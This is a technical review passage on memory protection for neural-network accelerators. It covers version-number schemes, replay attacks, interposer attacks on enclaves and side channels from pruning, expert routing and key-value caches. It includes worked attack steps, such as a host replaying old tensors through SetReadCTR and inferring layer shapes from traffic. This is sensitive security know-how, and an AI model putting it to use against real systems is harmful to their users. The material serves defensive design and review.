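
If two users share one input counter, a new input from the second user raises it, say from 7 to 8, and the chip then checks the first user's features with the wrong number. The check fails safely, but the first user's job stops. Giving each user a separate set of counters fixes this, but the same numbers can then occur for different users, so each user also needs a separate key.

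A shared key can expose one user's data to another. Suppose an enclave on a TNPU chip writes a private tensor under version number 5 and then finishes. The operating system gives the same physical memory to a second enclave, which the attacker wrote. Using a device on the memory bus, the attacker puts back the first enclave's ciphertext and tags. The second enclave then has the NPU read that address with version number 5.

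If both enclaves use the same memory keys, the tag matches and the NPU decrypts the private tensor for the attacker. TNPU's page record doesn't help, because the second enclave owns the page by then. Separate counters don't help either, because the attacker's application can supply any number. Lee and colleagues compare their encryption to Intel's Total Memory Encryption and do not mention separate keys for enclaves, so a reviewer should ask how an implementation manages its keys.

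GuardNN avoids this by serving one session at a time and changing the memory key for each session. A chip that switches between users could store several keys. An expanded AES-128 key takes 176 bytes, so keys for 16 users fit in less than 3 KB. Including a user identifier in the pad and tag calculations also works, provided the chip never gives a new user an old identifier under the same key.

### Counters that run out

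TNPU's diagram of the tag calculation shows a 4-byte version number, which has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible values. At 1,000 updates per second, it wraps around after about 50 days. This rate is plausible for a busy tile. A camera network that runs at 30 frames per second and writes a tile 32 times per frame makes 960 updates per second. With one write per frame, the number would take about four and a half years to wrap around.

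After the number wraps, an attacker who saved a block 50 days earlier can replay it successfully if the chip has kept the same key throughout. A phone that restarts often is therefore safe from this attack if each restart changes the key. A factory controller that runs for months is a more likely target.

Lee and colleagues do not explain what the application should do when the version number reaches its limit. The MGX paper says the AES key must change when a version number reaches its maximum, but does not describe how to change it during a run. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists TNPU's counters as 64 bits, long enough to last about 585 million years at 1,000 updates per second. TNPU's own diagram is the better guide to the published design, and a reviewer should check the width in any implementation.

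To be safe, a chip must prevent the number from wrapping around. The system can pause between inputs, choose new keys, and re-encrypt and re-tag the surviving data. For TNPU's largest test workload, with 75.6 MB of data, reading and rewriting everything, including tags, at 11 GB per second would take about 15 ms. A pause this short every seven weeks would barely affect performance, but somebody has to write and test the code for it.

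### When GuardNN's host supplies an old number

GuardNN lets the untrusted host choose the feature count for each read. A wrong count fails the tag check unless the host also restores the old data that match it.

Take a network with four layers of the same shape that alternate between two buffers. The input counter is 1 and the feature count starts at 1, so layers 1 and 3 write to address 8192 under counts 1 and 3. Layer 4 should read the output of layer 3. The host does the following:

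1. After layer 1, it copies the ciphertext and tags at address 8192.
2. It runs layers 2 and 3 normally.
3. It puts the copy back at address 8192.
4. It uses SetReadCTR to set the read count for that range to 1 instead of 3, and starts layer 4.

The chip checks the data against input 1 and count 1. The tag is genuine and matches, so layer 4 processes the output of layer 1. The user receives a correctly encrypted answer from a computation that ignored layers 2 and 3.

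| Count supplied by the host | Data at address 8192 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Layer 3 output | Correct run |
| 3 | Layer 1 output | Tag check fails |
| 1 | Layer 3 output | Tag check fails |
| 1 | Layer 1 output | Tag check passes, and only the signed record reveals the replay |

If the chip takes the input counter from its own register, the host can replay only data from the current input. A reviewer should confirm that the counter comes from this register, because a host that could set the whole version number could also replay data from earlier inputs.

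SignOutput signs a hash of the instructions and their operands, including the 1 that the host passed to SetReadCTR. The GuardNN paper says that the signature lets a user verify the correct sequence of instructions, but it does not work through this attack. The user can discover the attack only if they know the correct sequence.

A user who compiled the network on a trusted machine can calculate the expected hash. Otherwise, the user can ask the host for the full list of instructions, hash it and compare the result with the signed hash. A short program can then go through the list, record the count of the latest write to each address range, and check that each read uses the same count. In the example, it would find that the third Forward instruction wrote to address 8192 under count 3, but layer 4 read it under count 1.

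If every count in the record is right, the tags guarantee that the data were right. If the user doesn't check the record, GuardNN detects altered data but does not guarantee freshness, so the user should finish this check before acting on the answer.

Signing the whole sequence of commands is better than checking them one at a time. Wang and colleagues found that task attestation in current designs mostly covers individual commands, so a malicious host can reorder or insert them. GuardNN's hash reveals such changes only if the user checks it.

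The chip could catch the attack by itself if it kept a table of recent writes. Sixteen entries, each with two 8-byte addresses and an 8-byte count, take 384 bytes. The chip would reject any read count that did not match the table, but it would need a rule for when the table is full.

TNPU avoids the problem because a trusted enclave supplies the version numbers for both reads and writes. If a hostile operating system puts back an old tensor, the enclave still supplies the current number, so the NPU aborts at the first block that fails the integrity check. The user checks the enclave once at the start and doesn't need a record of every instruction, but has to trust the application and the processor.

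### What the 2025 attacks showed

Three attacks in 2025, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, made trust in processor enclaves harder to justify. All three place a device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot, and they targeted server processors without replay protection. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the encryption in these processors as a step back from Intel's older PC chips, taken to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

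Battering RAM is the attack that uses replay. Its interposer, which KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros, first acts like ordinary memory and later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying this allows "corruption or replay of encrypted memory". The attack works against Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on systems with DDR4 memory.

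AMD tried to stop replay by controlling access to memory. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, a hardware table prevents a hostile hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, from writing old data back or mapping two addresses to one page. The table has no effect on an interposer, which sits outside the processor. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes an attack that replays another protected virtual machine's state to get past AMD's attestation measurements.

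WireTap and TEE.fail exploit deterministic encryption by observing memory without modifying it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap extracted an SGX attestation key with second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5 memory, also for under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that still had fully trusted status.

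These two attacks exploit deterministic encryption and do not directly test replay protection. But a version number in the encryption would have obstructed them too. *TEE Anchor* notes that the older client version of SGX resisted such attacks because its tweak changed with every write.

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth Xeon Scalable generations and Xeon 6 among the affected processors. AMD regards physical attacks as outside SEV-SNP's scope and says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan any mitigation. Intel has suggested the integrity mode of its multi-key memory encryption as extra protection against redirected addresses. Without freshness, an old block at its original address would still pass that mode's tag check.

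### Lessons for accelerators

An accelerator with correct on-chip version numbers should withstand the replay part of Battering RAM. The tag check fails if the interposer restores an old block, discards a newer write or returns data from a different address, so the chip doesn't have to detect the interposer at startup.

Designs that store version numbers in an enclave need a closer check, because the enclave's memory may not be protected against replay. If a designer moved TNPU's table to a server processor without an integrity tree, an attacker could restore an old table entry together with the matching tensor, and the check would pass. The table took 7.5 KB or less in the published tests, so it could stay on the chip instead. Xuan and colleagues and the survey by Wang and colleagues both describe TNPU's version numbers as stored on the chip, but Lee and colleagues put the table in protected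 DRAM.

A stolen attestation key is an even bigger problem for these designs. An attacker can use it to forge a processor report that presents an ordinary program as a trusted enclave, and then choose the version numbers or read the data directly. Chuang and colleagues used an attestation from a different computer to pass NVIDIA's attestation check while running GPU workloads without any protection. The user therefore has to know that the chip that signed the report is the one running the workload.

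GuardNN links the two by using the chip's own key to set up the session and sign the results. Its prototype's firmware fits in 256 KB of on-chip memory, so it can sign without putting secret values on the memory bus. Moving this work to off-chip memory to save space would expose it to the kind of observation that broke the processors' keys.

The three attacks targeted plug-in memory modules attached to processors, so they apply most directly to accelerators that use the same kind of memory. Wang and colleagues consider memory soldered to an accelerator's circuit board open to probing as well, but they rate the physical threat to stacked memory, which many data-centre accelerators use, as minimal. None of the three attacks tested that rating, so a reviewer should treat stacked memory as harder to reach and still ask what would happen if someone replayed its contents.

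## Handling workloads whose memory accesses vary at run time

The examples so far assume that the accelerator makes the same accesses for every input. But some networks skip values that turn out to be zero, and language models store more data with every token they process. For each of these workloads, a designer has to check whether the chip can still work out every version number and whether the accesses reveal a secret.

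*TENNOR* (2026) calls a computation oblivious if its memory access pattern depends only on public information, such as the length of the input. Encryption does not make a computation oblivious, because it leaves the addresses visible.

### Dynamic pruning

Static pruning removes weights or features before the run, so the schedule stays fixed. Dynamic pruning skips work during the run, usually because a value is zero, and the skipped accesses differ from one input to the next.

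MGX can handle this because an unused version number is harmless. Suppose a row of features is 0, 5, 0, 0, 7, 0. In compressed sparse row format, the chip stores the values 5 and 7, their column numbers, 1 and 4 (counting from 0), and a pointer to where the row ends. All three arrays use the layer's usual version number, such as 258 in the earlier example. Another image might produce four non-zero values and fill more of the buffer, but each address still receives at most one write per version number.

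When processing the next layer, the chip uses the row pointers to determine where to stop, so it never reads a location that it skipped. Hua and colleagues give pseudo-code that stores each positive value separately. In hardware, several small values share a 16-byte cipher block, so the chip has to collect a full block before encrypting it and pad the last one with zeros.

They tested the method in software on the image classifier ResNet-50 and counted the feature accesses for each image:

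| Method | Fewest accesses | Most accesses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sparse row or column | 1,936,000 | 2,239,000 | 16% |
| Run-length coding (stores the length of each run of zeros) | 1,322,000 | 1,426,000 | 8% |
| Skipping channels that are over 90% zero | 1,796,000 | 1,827,000 | 2% |

The version numbers are correct in every case, but the amount of traffic depends on the image. *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns* (Wu, Tiwari and colleagues, 2021) shows that an attacker can use this traffic to guess the model's output. The attacker has a copy of the model and can see addresses but not decrypted data. The attacker runs other images through the copy, counts the non-zero values in each channel, and trains a small network to predict the classification from these counts.

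| Network and image set | Random guess | Attack | Attack with values grouped in eights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 77.4% | 51.5% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 1% | 64.1% | 40.6% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.1% | 24.4% | 19.7% |

The last column gives results for an attacker who sees only how many groups of eight values the chip accesses. Grouping weakens the attack, but it still does far better than chance. Wu and colleagues only simulated the attack and leave open whether it works on real systems. Even so, the classification is one of the secrets that memory encryption should protect, so a reviewer should assume that dynamic pruning leaks it until someone shows otherwise.

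Shrivastava and Sarangi exclude pruning based on values from Seculator's threat model and say that all earlier work does the same, although MGX covers such pruning. The simplest defence is to write every feature map at full size. The chip can still skip multiplications by zero to save energy, as long as the number skipped doesn't change how long each layer takes.

### What addresses reveal about a network

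Even without pruning, an observer can work out much of a network's structure. The observer can tell weights from features because the chip never writes to the weights during inference. The observer can then use the amount of each to set up equations for the layer's dimensions.

Suppose the attacker knows that a layer's input has 16 × 16 positions and 16 channels, with one byte per value. The layer reads 4,608 bytes of weights and writes 8,192 bytes of output. If it has D filters of size F × F and its output is W positions wide, then

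F² × 16 × D = 4,608

W² × D = 8,192

The first equation gives F²D = 288. Only three combinations of whole numbers fit both equations:

- F = 3, D = 32, W = 16
- F = 6, D = 8, W = 32
- F = 12, D = 2, W = 64

An ordinary convolution does not make its output wider than its input, so the layer must have 32 filters of size 3 × 3. The attacker now knows the next layer's input and can repeat the calculation.

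Real layers leave more ambiguity. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack that narrowed AlexNet to 24 possible structures. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) uses the accelerator's pattern of data reuse to narrow the possible structures one layer at a time.

Compression invalidates these equations, but it can leak the network's structure in another way. *SparseLock* (2023) describes an attack that uses the edges of a feature map, where part of each filter extends past the border and contributes nothing. The number of non-zero outputs therefore differs between the edge and the centre, which reveals the filter's size.

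MGX and GuardNN treat the structure as public, so these attacks do not break their guarantees. But pruning can also leak the weights, which both designs do protect. Suppose a layer computes 4x − 6, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The chip does not write zeros, so it writes nothing until x passes 1.5. An attacker who can choose inputs and watch for writes can find this point by binary search and learn that the bias is −1.5 times the weight. According to the survey, attackers can infer these ratios very precisely.

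### Padding layers and shaping traffic

Seculator does not prevent an attacker from inferring the network's structure, but an extension called Seculator+ adds junk data to each layer to hide its real size. Shrivastava and Sarangi enlarged a 32 × 32 × 3 layer in steps to 192 × 192 × 3, which has 36 times as many values. They found that Seculator scaled better than the designs they compared it with. The experiment measured run time and did not test whether an attacker could still recover the structure.

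The padding has to cover the weights as well as the features. If the chip in the example padded only its output, the 4,608 bytes of weights would still reveal that F²D = 288. Padding does not complicate version numbers, because the designer fixes the amount of padding before the run.

Another approach hides how fast the accelerator uses memory. Obsidian does this with a circuit called a traffic shaper, an idea Banerjee and colleagues took from an earlier design, Sesame. Memory requests wait in a queue, and the shaper sends one at fixed intervals. It sends a fake request if the queue is empty, and the accelerator waits if the queue is full.

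The shaper must use one rate for the whole model because a change of rate would reveal a change of layer. Suppose two layers each need 1 ms to compute, but layer 1 needs 2 MB of data and layer 2 needs 6 MB. At 6 GB per second, neither layer waits for data, but the shaper sends 4 MB of fake requests during layer 1. At 4 GB per second, it sends only 2 MB of fake requests, but layer 2 takes 1.5 ms.

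Obsidian tries different rates and picks the one with the lowest energy-delay product. Its compiler then replaces fake requests with useful ones. In the example, the chip could load 2 MB of layer 2's weights during layer 1. Layer 2 would then need only 4 MB more and would finish in 1 ms even at the lower rate. Loading the weights early requires 2 MB of spare buffer space.

Better schedules and shaper settings cut run time by 20.5% on a cloud accelerator and 8.4% on an edge accelerator. Reordering the loads then cut it by a further 9.1% and 12.2%, respectively. The baseline already had encryption and a shaper, so these figures do not measure how much shaping slows a chip compared with an unprotected one.

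Fake writes must go to a reserved area so that they do not overwrite real data, and they must never reuse a pad. Filling them with random bits is enough, because the chip never reads them back.

A shaper hides the rate of traffic, but an attacker with a probe on the address lines can still see which addresses the chip uses and how long the whole run takes. Language models are especially exposed because they begin by looking up a table row for each token (a word or part of a word), which lets the attacker work out the prompt from the addresses alone. For example, if the table starts at address 4,194,304 and each row takes 2,048 bytes, a read at 22,626,304 must be for token 9,000.

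Reading the whole table for every token would hide which row is needed, but with 50,000 such rows, that means reading about 100 MB each time. Oblivious RAM is the general alternative. *OTRO* (2026) applies a version of it to tokenization, the step that turns text into token numbers. A designer who uses oblivious RAM for the table should confirm that the chip can also number the writes made when the data is shuffled.

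### Numbering a key-value cache

A language model first processes the whole prompt (prefill) and then generates one token at a time (decoding). For every token, each layer stores a key vector and a value vector so that later tokens can refer back to them. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) notes that memory bandwidth and reads of this key-value cache often limit decoding speed.

Serving software divides the cache into pages. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, a page typically holds 16 tokens, according to *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026). The program fills a page, leaves it unchanged while anyone needs it, and later reuses it for other tokens. The order of reuse depends on which conversations arrive and how long they last, so the chip cannot derive it from a schedule.

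The chip can count the allocations instead. The following scheme is not from a published paper, but it follows from the uniqueness and correctness requirements:

1. When a conversation takes a free page, the chip adds one to an allocation counter and records the result as the page's generation.
2. The chip uses the generation as the version number for everything in that page. It accepts a write only to the next empty slot.
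3. When the conversation ends, the chip deletes the record.

With pages of four tokens, a short run might look like this:

| Event | Page | Generation | Slots written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation A processes four tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| A adds a fifth token | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A ends and frees both pages | – | – | – |
| Conversation B processes three tokens | 1 | 3 | 1 to 3 |

If an attacker puts A's third entry back into page 1, the chip checks it against generation 3 and the tag does not match. All layers can share the page's generation because their data have different addresses. Because all pages use a single counter, the chip does not have to store anything about free pages.

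A tag that covers several entries should also include the number of entries written so far. Suppose each entry takes 128 bytes and each tag covers four entries. The chip recomputes the tag after every new entry under the same generation, so without the count, an attacker could restore the block and tag from when the block held only two entries. The chip can work out the count from the length of the conversation. Under AES-GCM, recomputing the tag could also repeat a nonce, so one tag per entry is safer.

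The records are small enough to keep on the chip. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) gives the cache size for OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, as 400 KB per token. A page of 16 tokens takes 6.4 MB, so a 40 GB cache has 6,250 pages. With an 8-byte generation for each page, the table takes 50 KB.

### Who decides which page to use

The serving software still chooses the pages, but a designer should not rely on it to supply the generations too. *KVGuard* (2026), a tool for finding memory errors in these caches, covers 29 past bugs in vLLM and another serving program, SGLang, and found eight new safety violations. In the scheme above, if the software gives one page to two conversations, the page gets a new generation and the first conversation's next read fails its check.

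The chip also has to record who owns each page, or a hostile host could direct one user's conversation to another user's page. In GIFT, a trusted monitor tracks each page's owner and keeps its own copy of the page tables. Some programs let users share pages when their prompts begin with the same text. Sharing conflicts with giving every user a separate key, and *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) cites timing attacks that use shared caches to learn about other users' inputs. A cautious designer would allow sharing only within one user's conversations.

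When the accelerator runs out of memory, the software may move pages to the host's memory. The chip has to keep each page's generation while the page is there, or an attacker could return an older copy. GIFT avoids encrypting these pages by keeping them in memory that the serving software cannot access.

*PipeLLM* (2024) deals with a similar problem on NVIDIA's H100. The processor and the GPU encrypt transfers with AES-GCM and add one to a shared counter each time, so the order of the transfers matters. PipeLLM predicts which data the GPU will need and encrypts them early. Suppose it encrypts pages 3 and 7 under counter values 21 and 22, but the GPU needs page 7 first. The GPU expects 21, so it cannot decrypt the page. The processor could encrypt page 7 again under 21, but it would then have used 21 for two pages. This is safe only if the attacker never sees the discarded ciphertext of page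 3, so a reviewer should ask where the system keeps data encrypted early.

Phones can use a simpler layout. In *Dynamic Flow, Static Graph* (2026), a mobile NPU reads its cache from a fixed buffer of tens of megabytes that it shares with the processor. The addresses stay the same, but the contents change when the processor loads saved entries from its own memory or from flash storage. Each load needs a new generation, and the chip must check that the saved entries are current before accepting them.

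### Speculative tokens

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small model guess several tokens, which the large model checks in one pass. The large model computes keys and values for all the guesses. If it rejects some guesses, the software discards their keys and values and writes different ones in the same slots.

Speculative decoding breaks the scheme above, because the chip would write twice to the same address under one generation. For example, suppose the small model predicts the tokens for slots 6, 7 and 8, and the large model accepts only the first. The next pass writes slots 7 and 8 again with the same pads, and the rejected entries would still pass the tag check.

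One solution, again not from a paper, is to write guesses to a separate scratch area. The chip counts its passes through the model and uses that count as the version number there:

| Pass | Scratch slots written | Version number | Tokens accepted | Copied to the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1, 2, 3 | 41 | First only | Slot 6, under the page's generation |
| 42 | 1, 2, 3 | 42 | First two | Slots 7 and 8, under the page's generation |

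The accelerator writes each scratch slot once per pass and each slot in the page once per generation. Copying an accepted token takes one extra read and one extra write, a total of 800 KB for OPT-13B. This is tiny compared with the roughly 13 GB of weights the model reads in each pass, at one byte per weight. A chip with a large buffer could instead keep the guesses on the chip until the model has checked them, which would take 1.6 MB for four guesses.

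The number of accepted tokens depends on the text, so it can leak information. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* measured this number from the sizes of encrypted network packets and identified prompts and responses with more than 50% accuracy, even when every token was padded to the same length. In the scheme above, a probe on the memory bus would reveal the same number through the copies to the page. The chip can hide the number by making the same number of copies after every pass and sending the unneeded ones to a dummy page. The system must also send its output at a steady rate, or the network packets will still reveal the number of accepted tokens.

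An attacker may also want to slow the system down. *Speedbumps* (2026) studies inputs that make speculative decoding less efficient. Memory protection does not prevent this slowdown.

### Expert routing

Many large language models use a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. For example, DeepSeek-V2 Lite has 64 experts per layer and uses six for each token (Ding, Xu and colleagues, *MoEcho*, 2025).

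The weights of every expert can keep CTR_W as their version number, whatever the router chooses. The outputs are harder if the chip adds up each token's expert results in off-chip memory. Suppose each token uses two experts, token 1 uses experts 2 and 5, and token 2 uses experts 5 and 9. The chip runs the experts in order:

| Expert | Sum for token 1 | Sum for token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Write under 1 | – |
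| 5 | Read under 1, write under 2 | Write under 1 |
| 9 | – | Read under 1, write under 2 |

Partway through the layer, the tokens have different counts, depending on the data. But every token uses the same number of experts, so every sum ends with a count of 2. The chip needs to store a small count for each token only while the layer is running. For six experts, a count takes three bits, so 1,000 tokens need 375 bytes. The full version number combines the count with the pass and layer numbers. This numbering is also a construction rather than a published design.

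The addresses are a much bigger problem because they show which experts the chip reads. Ding and colleagues compared prompts about different illnesses on DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which has 1,664 experts across its layers. Clearly different workloads appeared in 353 experts between prompts about the common cold and haemophilia, and in 85 experts between prompts about two kinds of cancer. The researchers' full attack inferred private inputs from healthcare records with 99.8% success and reconstructed 92.8% of the model's responses. They used caches, performance counters and similar features of shared processors and GPUs, not a probe on the memory bus.

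Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, measured how much text an attacker could recover by knowing only which experts the model selects. They used gpt-oss-20b, which selects four of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. Their decoder, trained on 100 million tokens, recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. This recovery rate is plausible because they estimate that the selections carry up to 206 bits per token, and identifying one of the model's 201,088 tokens takes fewer than 18.

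The test assumed that the attacker knew which experts each token used in every layer. During prefill, a bus probe would reveal only each expert's total load, because the chip groups the tokens by expert. During decoding for a single user, the chip processes one token at a time, so the attacker can tell from the reads exactly which experts it uses.

Reading every expert for every token would hide which experts the model chose, but it would multiply expert traffic by eight for gpt-oss-20b and by nearly 11 for DeepSeek-V2 Lite. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest lower-overhead defenses, such as dummy work and periodically rearranging the experts, but did not measure the overhead. They found that random errors in the observed choices made the attack less accurate but did not stop it. If the chip moves experts in memory, it has to give the moved weights a new version number.

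Large batches also help hide which experts each token uses. If 32 tokens from different users were each routed to four of 32 experts at random, the chip would read about 98.6% of the experts in each layer. Real routing is less even, and the amount of data going to each expert would still vary. A device with one user doesn't get this protection.

### Batches that change during a run

Servers add new conversations to a batch and remove finished ones after every pass. MGX's input counter does not fit this pattern, because one pass may include the fiftieth token of one conversation and the first of another.

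Counting passes solves the problem, because the version number for features can then be the pass count joined to the layer identifier, regardless of which conversations are in the batch. A smaller batch leaves part of the buffer unused, which is as harmless as skipped writes in dynamic pruning. Only the key-value cache has to be kept from one pass to the next, and its pages have their own generations.

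A language-model accelerator would therefore need three counters, for weights, passes and page allocations, as well as the table of pages. Batches mix several users' features in one tensor, so those features have to share a key. This is acceptable if the chip generates every feature version number, so that no user can choose one. The chip can still use a different key for each user's cache pages.

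The batch size and the length of each conversation remain visible. A server can round both up to fixed sizes, but this adds work.

### Checks inside low-bit weights

*SILK* authenticates a language model's data without storing a separate tag for every small block. It embeds most of the checks in the lowest bits of the data. The method suits quantized models, which store each number in four or eight bits.

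For 4-bit weights, SILK works on units of 512 weights, or 256 bytes. The lowest bits of these weights must satisfy a secret set of 36 equations. Many combinations of bits satisfy them, so the software can choose the one that changes the model least.

Here is a small version with four weights and two equations. Let the lowest bits be z₁ to z₄. The secret equations are

z₁ ⊕ z₃ ⊕ z₄ = 1

z₂ ⊕ z₃ = 1

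The weights' lowest bits are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the first equation gives 0 and fails, while the second gives 1 and holds. Flipping z₁ or z₄ fixes the first equation without changing the second. The software flips whichever of the two does less harm.

The right-hand sides of the equations come from a keyed calculation over the data, so flipping bits to satisfy the equations would also change their right-hand sides. SILK avoids this by calculating each unit's check from that unit's upper bits and the previous unit's lowest bits, so a unit's own lowest bits enter the calculation one step later. After 32 units, or 8 KiB of 4-bit weights, an ordinary 128-bit tag covers everything.

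The chip can start computing before it reaches that tag. In the fastest setting, it uses a unit once both that unit and the next one have passed their checks, but it holds back results until the full tag has passed.

Features and cache entries are new in every run, so the software cannot prepare their lowest bits in advance. SILK uses spare codes instead. An 8-bit number can represent −128 to 127, but many models use only −127 to 127. SILK treats −128 as a second way to write zero, so every zero can carry one bit of the check. If there are too few zeros, the chip overwrites the lowest bits of selected values. For 8-bit caches, SILK had to store 85.4% of the check bits in these overwritten positions.

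SILK's on-chip record for each stream of keys or values also includes a generation, which is the closest published equivalent to the page generations described above. Its security analysis assumes that the chip writes checks only once for each position and context. Speculative decoding would break this assumption if the chip overwrote discarded tokens in place, so speculative decoding would need a scratch area or a new generation here too.

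The tests used simulated hardware and compared SILK with conventional tags. One baseline, Dual MAC-256, stores a 32-bit tag for every 256 bytes and a longer one for every 32 units. With memory supplying 4 bytes per cycle, protection added this much to run time:

| Workload | SILK | Dual MAC-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading all weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.41% | 1.95% |
| Attention with a key-value cache | 0.15% | 2.65% |

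The changes to the weights had little effect on quality. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by less than 0.4% on average for the 4-bit models. On the small model TinyLlama, it rose by 0.07%, compared with 29.5% when the software put the checks in fixed positions.

SILK's guard logic takes up about 28% more area than Dual MAC-256's. SILK also handles scattered reads poorly, because the chip has to read from the beginning of a segment. Reading a random 512-byte piece of the weights moved 8.7 times as much data as the chip needed. Whole experts are large enough to start at segment boundaries, but the rows of a token table are too small.

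The software has to embed the checks again for each key, which takes about twice as long as quantization alone. If every device has its own key, a company that ships a model to a million phones needs a separate version for each one. A trusted chip could embed the checks when the model arrives, but only if it had enough time and memory.

SILK protects integrity but not secrecy. A designer who wants both can embed the checks in the data and then encrypt it in counter mode, which does not change the size of either. The chip then needs version numbers for the pads. For the cache, it could use the generations that SILK already records.

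### Other designs for language models

Several recent systems protect language models by isolating memory instead of encrypting it while the model runs. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) protects a Huawei NPU without trusting the host. The NPU first cuts off the host's access to its memory, then decrypts the model and the user's data there. It also checks the list of tasks before running them, so that the host cannot add one that copies out secrets. The slowdown was 0.91% for a small model and 0.028% for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

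The overhead is low partly because the data stay in plaintext in the NPU's stacked memory while the NPU works, so the design depends on attackers being unable to reach that memory. *TZ-LLM* (2025) also uses isolation, through Arm's TrustZone, which separates trusted software from the rest of a device. *TZ-LLM* lets both sides take turns on the NPU. TrustZone alone does not encrypt off-chip memory, so a phone that faces physical attacks also needs encryption.

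*Shadow in the Cache* (2025) disguises the key-value cache in software with megabytes of secret matrices. It assumes that a trusted environment protects these matrices and leaves efficient key changes to future work. A chip with counter-mode encryption needs only a 16-byte key and the page generations, and it can change the key whenever it empties the cache.

SILK, ASCEND-CC and SecNPU (Peng and colleagues) place side channels outside their threat models. A designer who adopts one of them for a mixture-of-experts model has to address any side-channel leakage from the expert reads separately.

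## Measuring the cost and reading published figures

Memory protection adds to an accelerator's memory traffic, run time, start-up time and chip area. Papers often reduce these to one percentage, which can differ widely for the same design. GuardNN lengthens a run by about 5% according to its designers, but another group found it 44% slower than an unprotected chip.

### From traffic to run time

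Extra traffic slows an accelerator only when the accelerator is waiting for memory. Suppose a network has two layers. The first needs 10 ms of arithmetic, the second needs 4 ms, and each takes 8 ms to move its data. Arithmetic and transfers overlap, so each layer takes as long as the slower of the two. If protection adds 25% to the traffic, the slowdown depends on the memory bandwidth:

| Memory bandwidth | Without protection | With protection | Slowdown |
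|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 32 ms | 40 ms | 25% |
| Original | 18 ms | 20 ms | 11% |
| Double | 14 ms | 15 ms | 7% |

In the MGX preprint, Hua and colleagues varied the number of memory channels. AlexNet took 33.7 ms with one channel, 16.5 ms with two and 14.2 ms with four, so memory was the main limit only with one channel. Their main results use two channels, where conventional protection added 29.0% to inference traffic but only 15% to run time. The slowdown was much larger with one channel.

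A good test runs the same network and schedule without protection, with encryption only, with encryption and tags, and with a conventional integrity tree. The differences show which part of the protection causes the slowdown. In the GuardNN simulations, Hua and colleagues found that encryption alone made inference take 1.04 times as long and training 1.05 times as long. Adding tags raised these factors to 1.05 and 1.07. Most of the slowdown came from encryption, which adds no traffic, and removing the tags would have saved only one or two percentage points.

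The GuardNN paper prints these factors as "1.04%" and "1.05%" in its text. This is almost certainly a mistake, because its comparison table lists 1.05 as a multiple of the unprotected run time for VGG16, and the text beside the table gives the overhead as 5%. Copying the printed percentages would understate GuardNN's slowdown by a factor of about five.

### The test set-ups

The published tests differ in almost everything that affects the result. "Baseline" here means the conventional protection each paper used for comparison, which stores version numbers and an integrity tree in DRAM.

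| Test | Memory | On-chip buffer | Bytes per value | Data covered by each tag or check | Baseline's caches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX, 2020 | Two DDR3 channels, about 21 GB/s at peak | 1.9 MB | 1 | 1 KB | 4 KB, shared |
| GuardNN, simulated | DDR4 | 24 MB | – | 512 bytes | One shared cache |
| TNPU, small | 11 GB/s | 480 KB | 2 | 64 bytes | 4 KB counters, 4 KB tree, 8 KB tags |
| TNPU, large | 22 GB/s | 1 MB | 2 | 64 bytes | Same as small |
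| Seculator | Two DDR4 channels | 240 KB | 4 | One layer | 4 KB counters, 8 KB tags |
| SeDA and its 2026 successor, server | 20 GB/s | 24 MB | 1 | One layer | 16 KB version numbers, 8 KB tags |
| SeDA and its 2026 successor, edge | 10 GB/s | 480 KB | 1 | One layer | 16 KB version numbers, 8 KB tags |

Seculator's simulated chip uses four-byte values, while SeDA's uses one-byte values. This difference is easy to miss, but it means Seculator's chip must move four times as much data for the same multiplication, so it depends more heavily on memory.

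The reduction in run time also depends on how many accelerators share the caches. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, TNPU cut the small NPU's run time by 10.0% compared with the baseline. When three NPUs shared the same caches and memory, the reduction grew to 13.3%, because the baseline had more cache misses.

### The main results

The next table gives the average increases over an unprotected chip. The run times for Seculator and SeDA are conversions, explained below.

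| Design and workload | Extra traffic | Extra run time | Baseline's extra traffic | Baseline's extra run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (2020), inference | 0.8% | Under 1% | 29.0% | 15% |
| MGX (2020), training | 0.2% | Under 1% | 33.9% | 24% |
| MGX (2022), inference | – | 3.2% | 36.1% | 28%, averaged with training |
| MGX (2022), training | – | 4.7% | 40.4% | 28%, averaged with inference |
| GuardNN, simulated inference | 2.4% | 5% | 35.3% | 25% |
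| GuardNN, simulated training | 2.3% | 7% | 37.8% | 29% |
| TNPU, small | 12.3% | 9.0% | 23.3% | 21.1% |
| TNPU, large | – | 8.6% | – | 17.3% |
| Seculator | – | About 5% | – | 32% |
| SeDA and its successor, server | 0.12% | Almost none | 30% | 28.3% |
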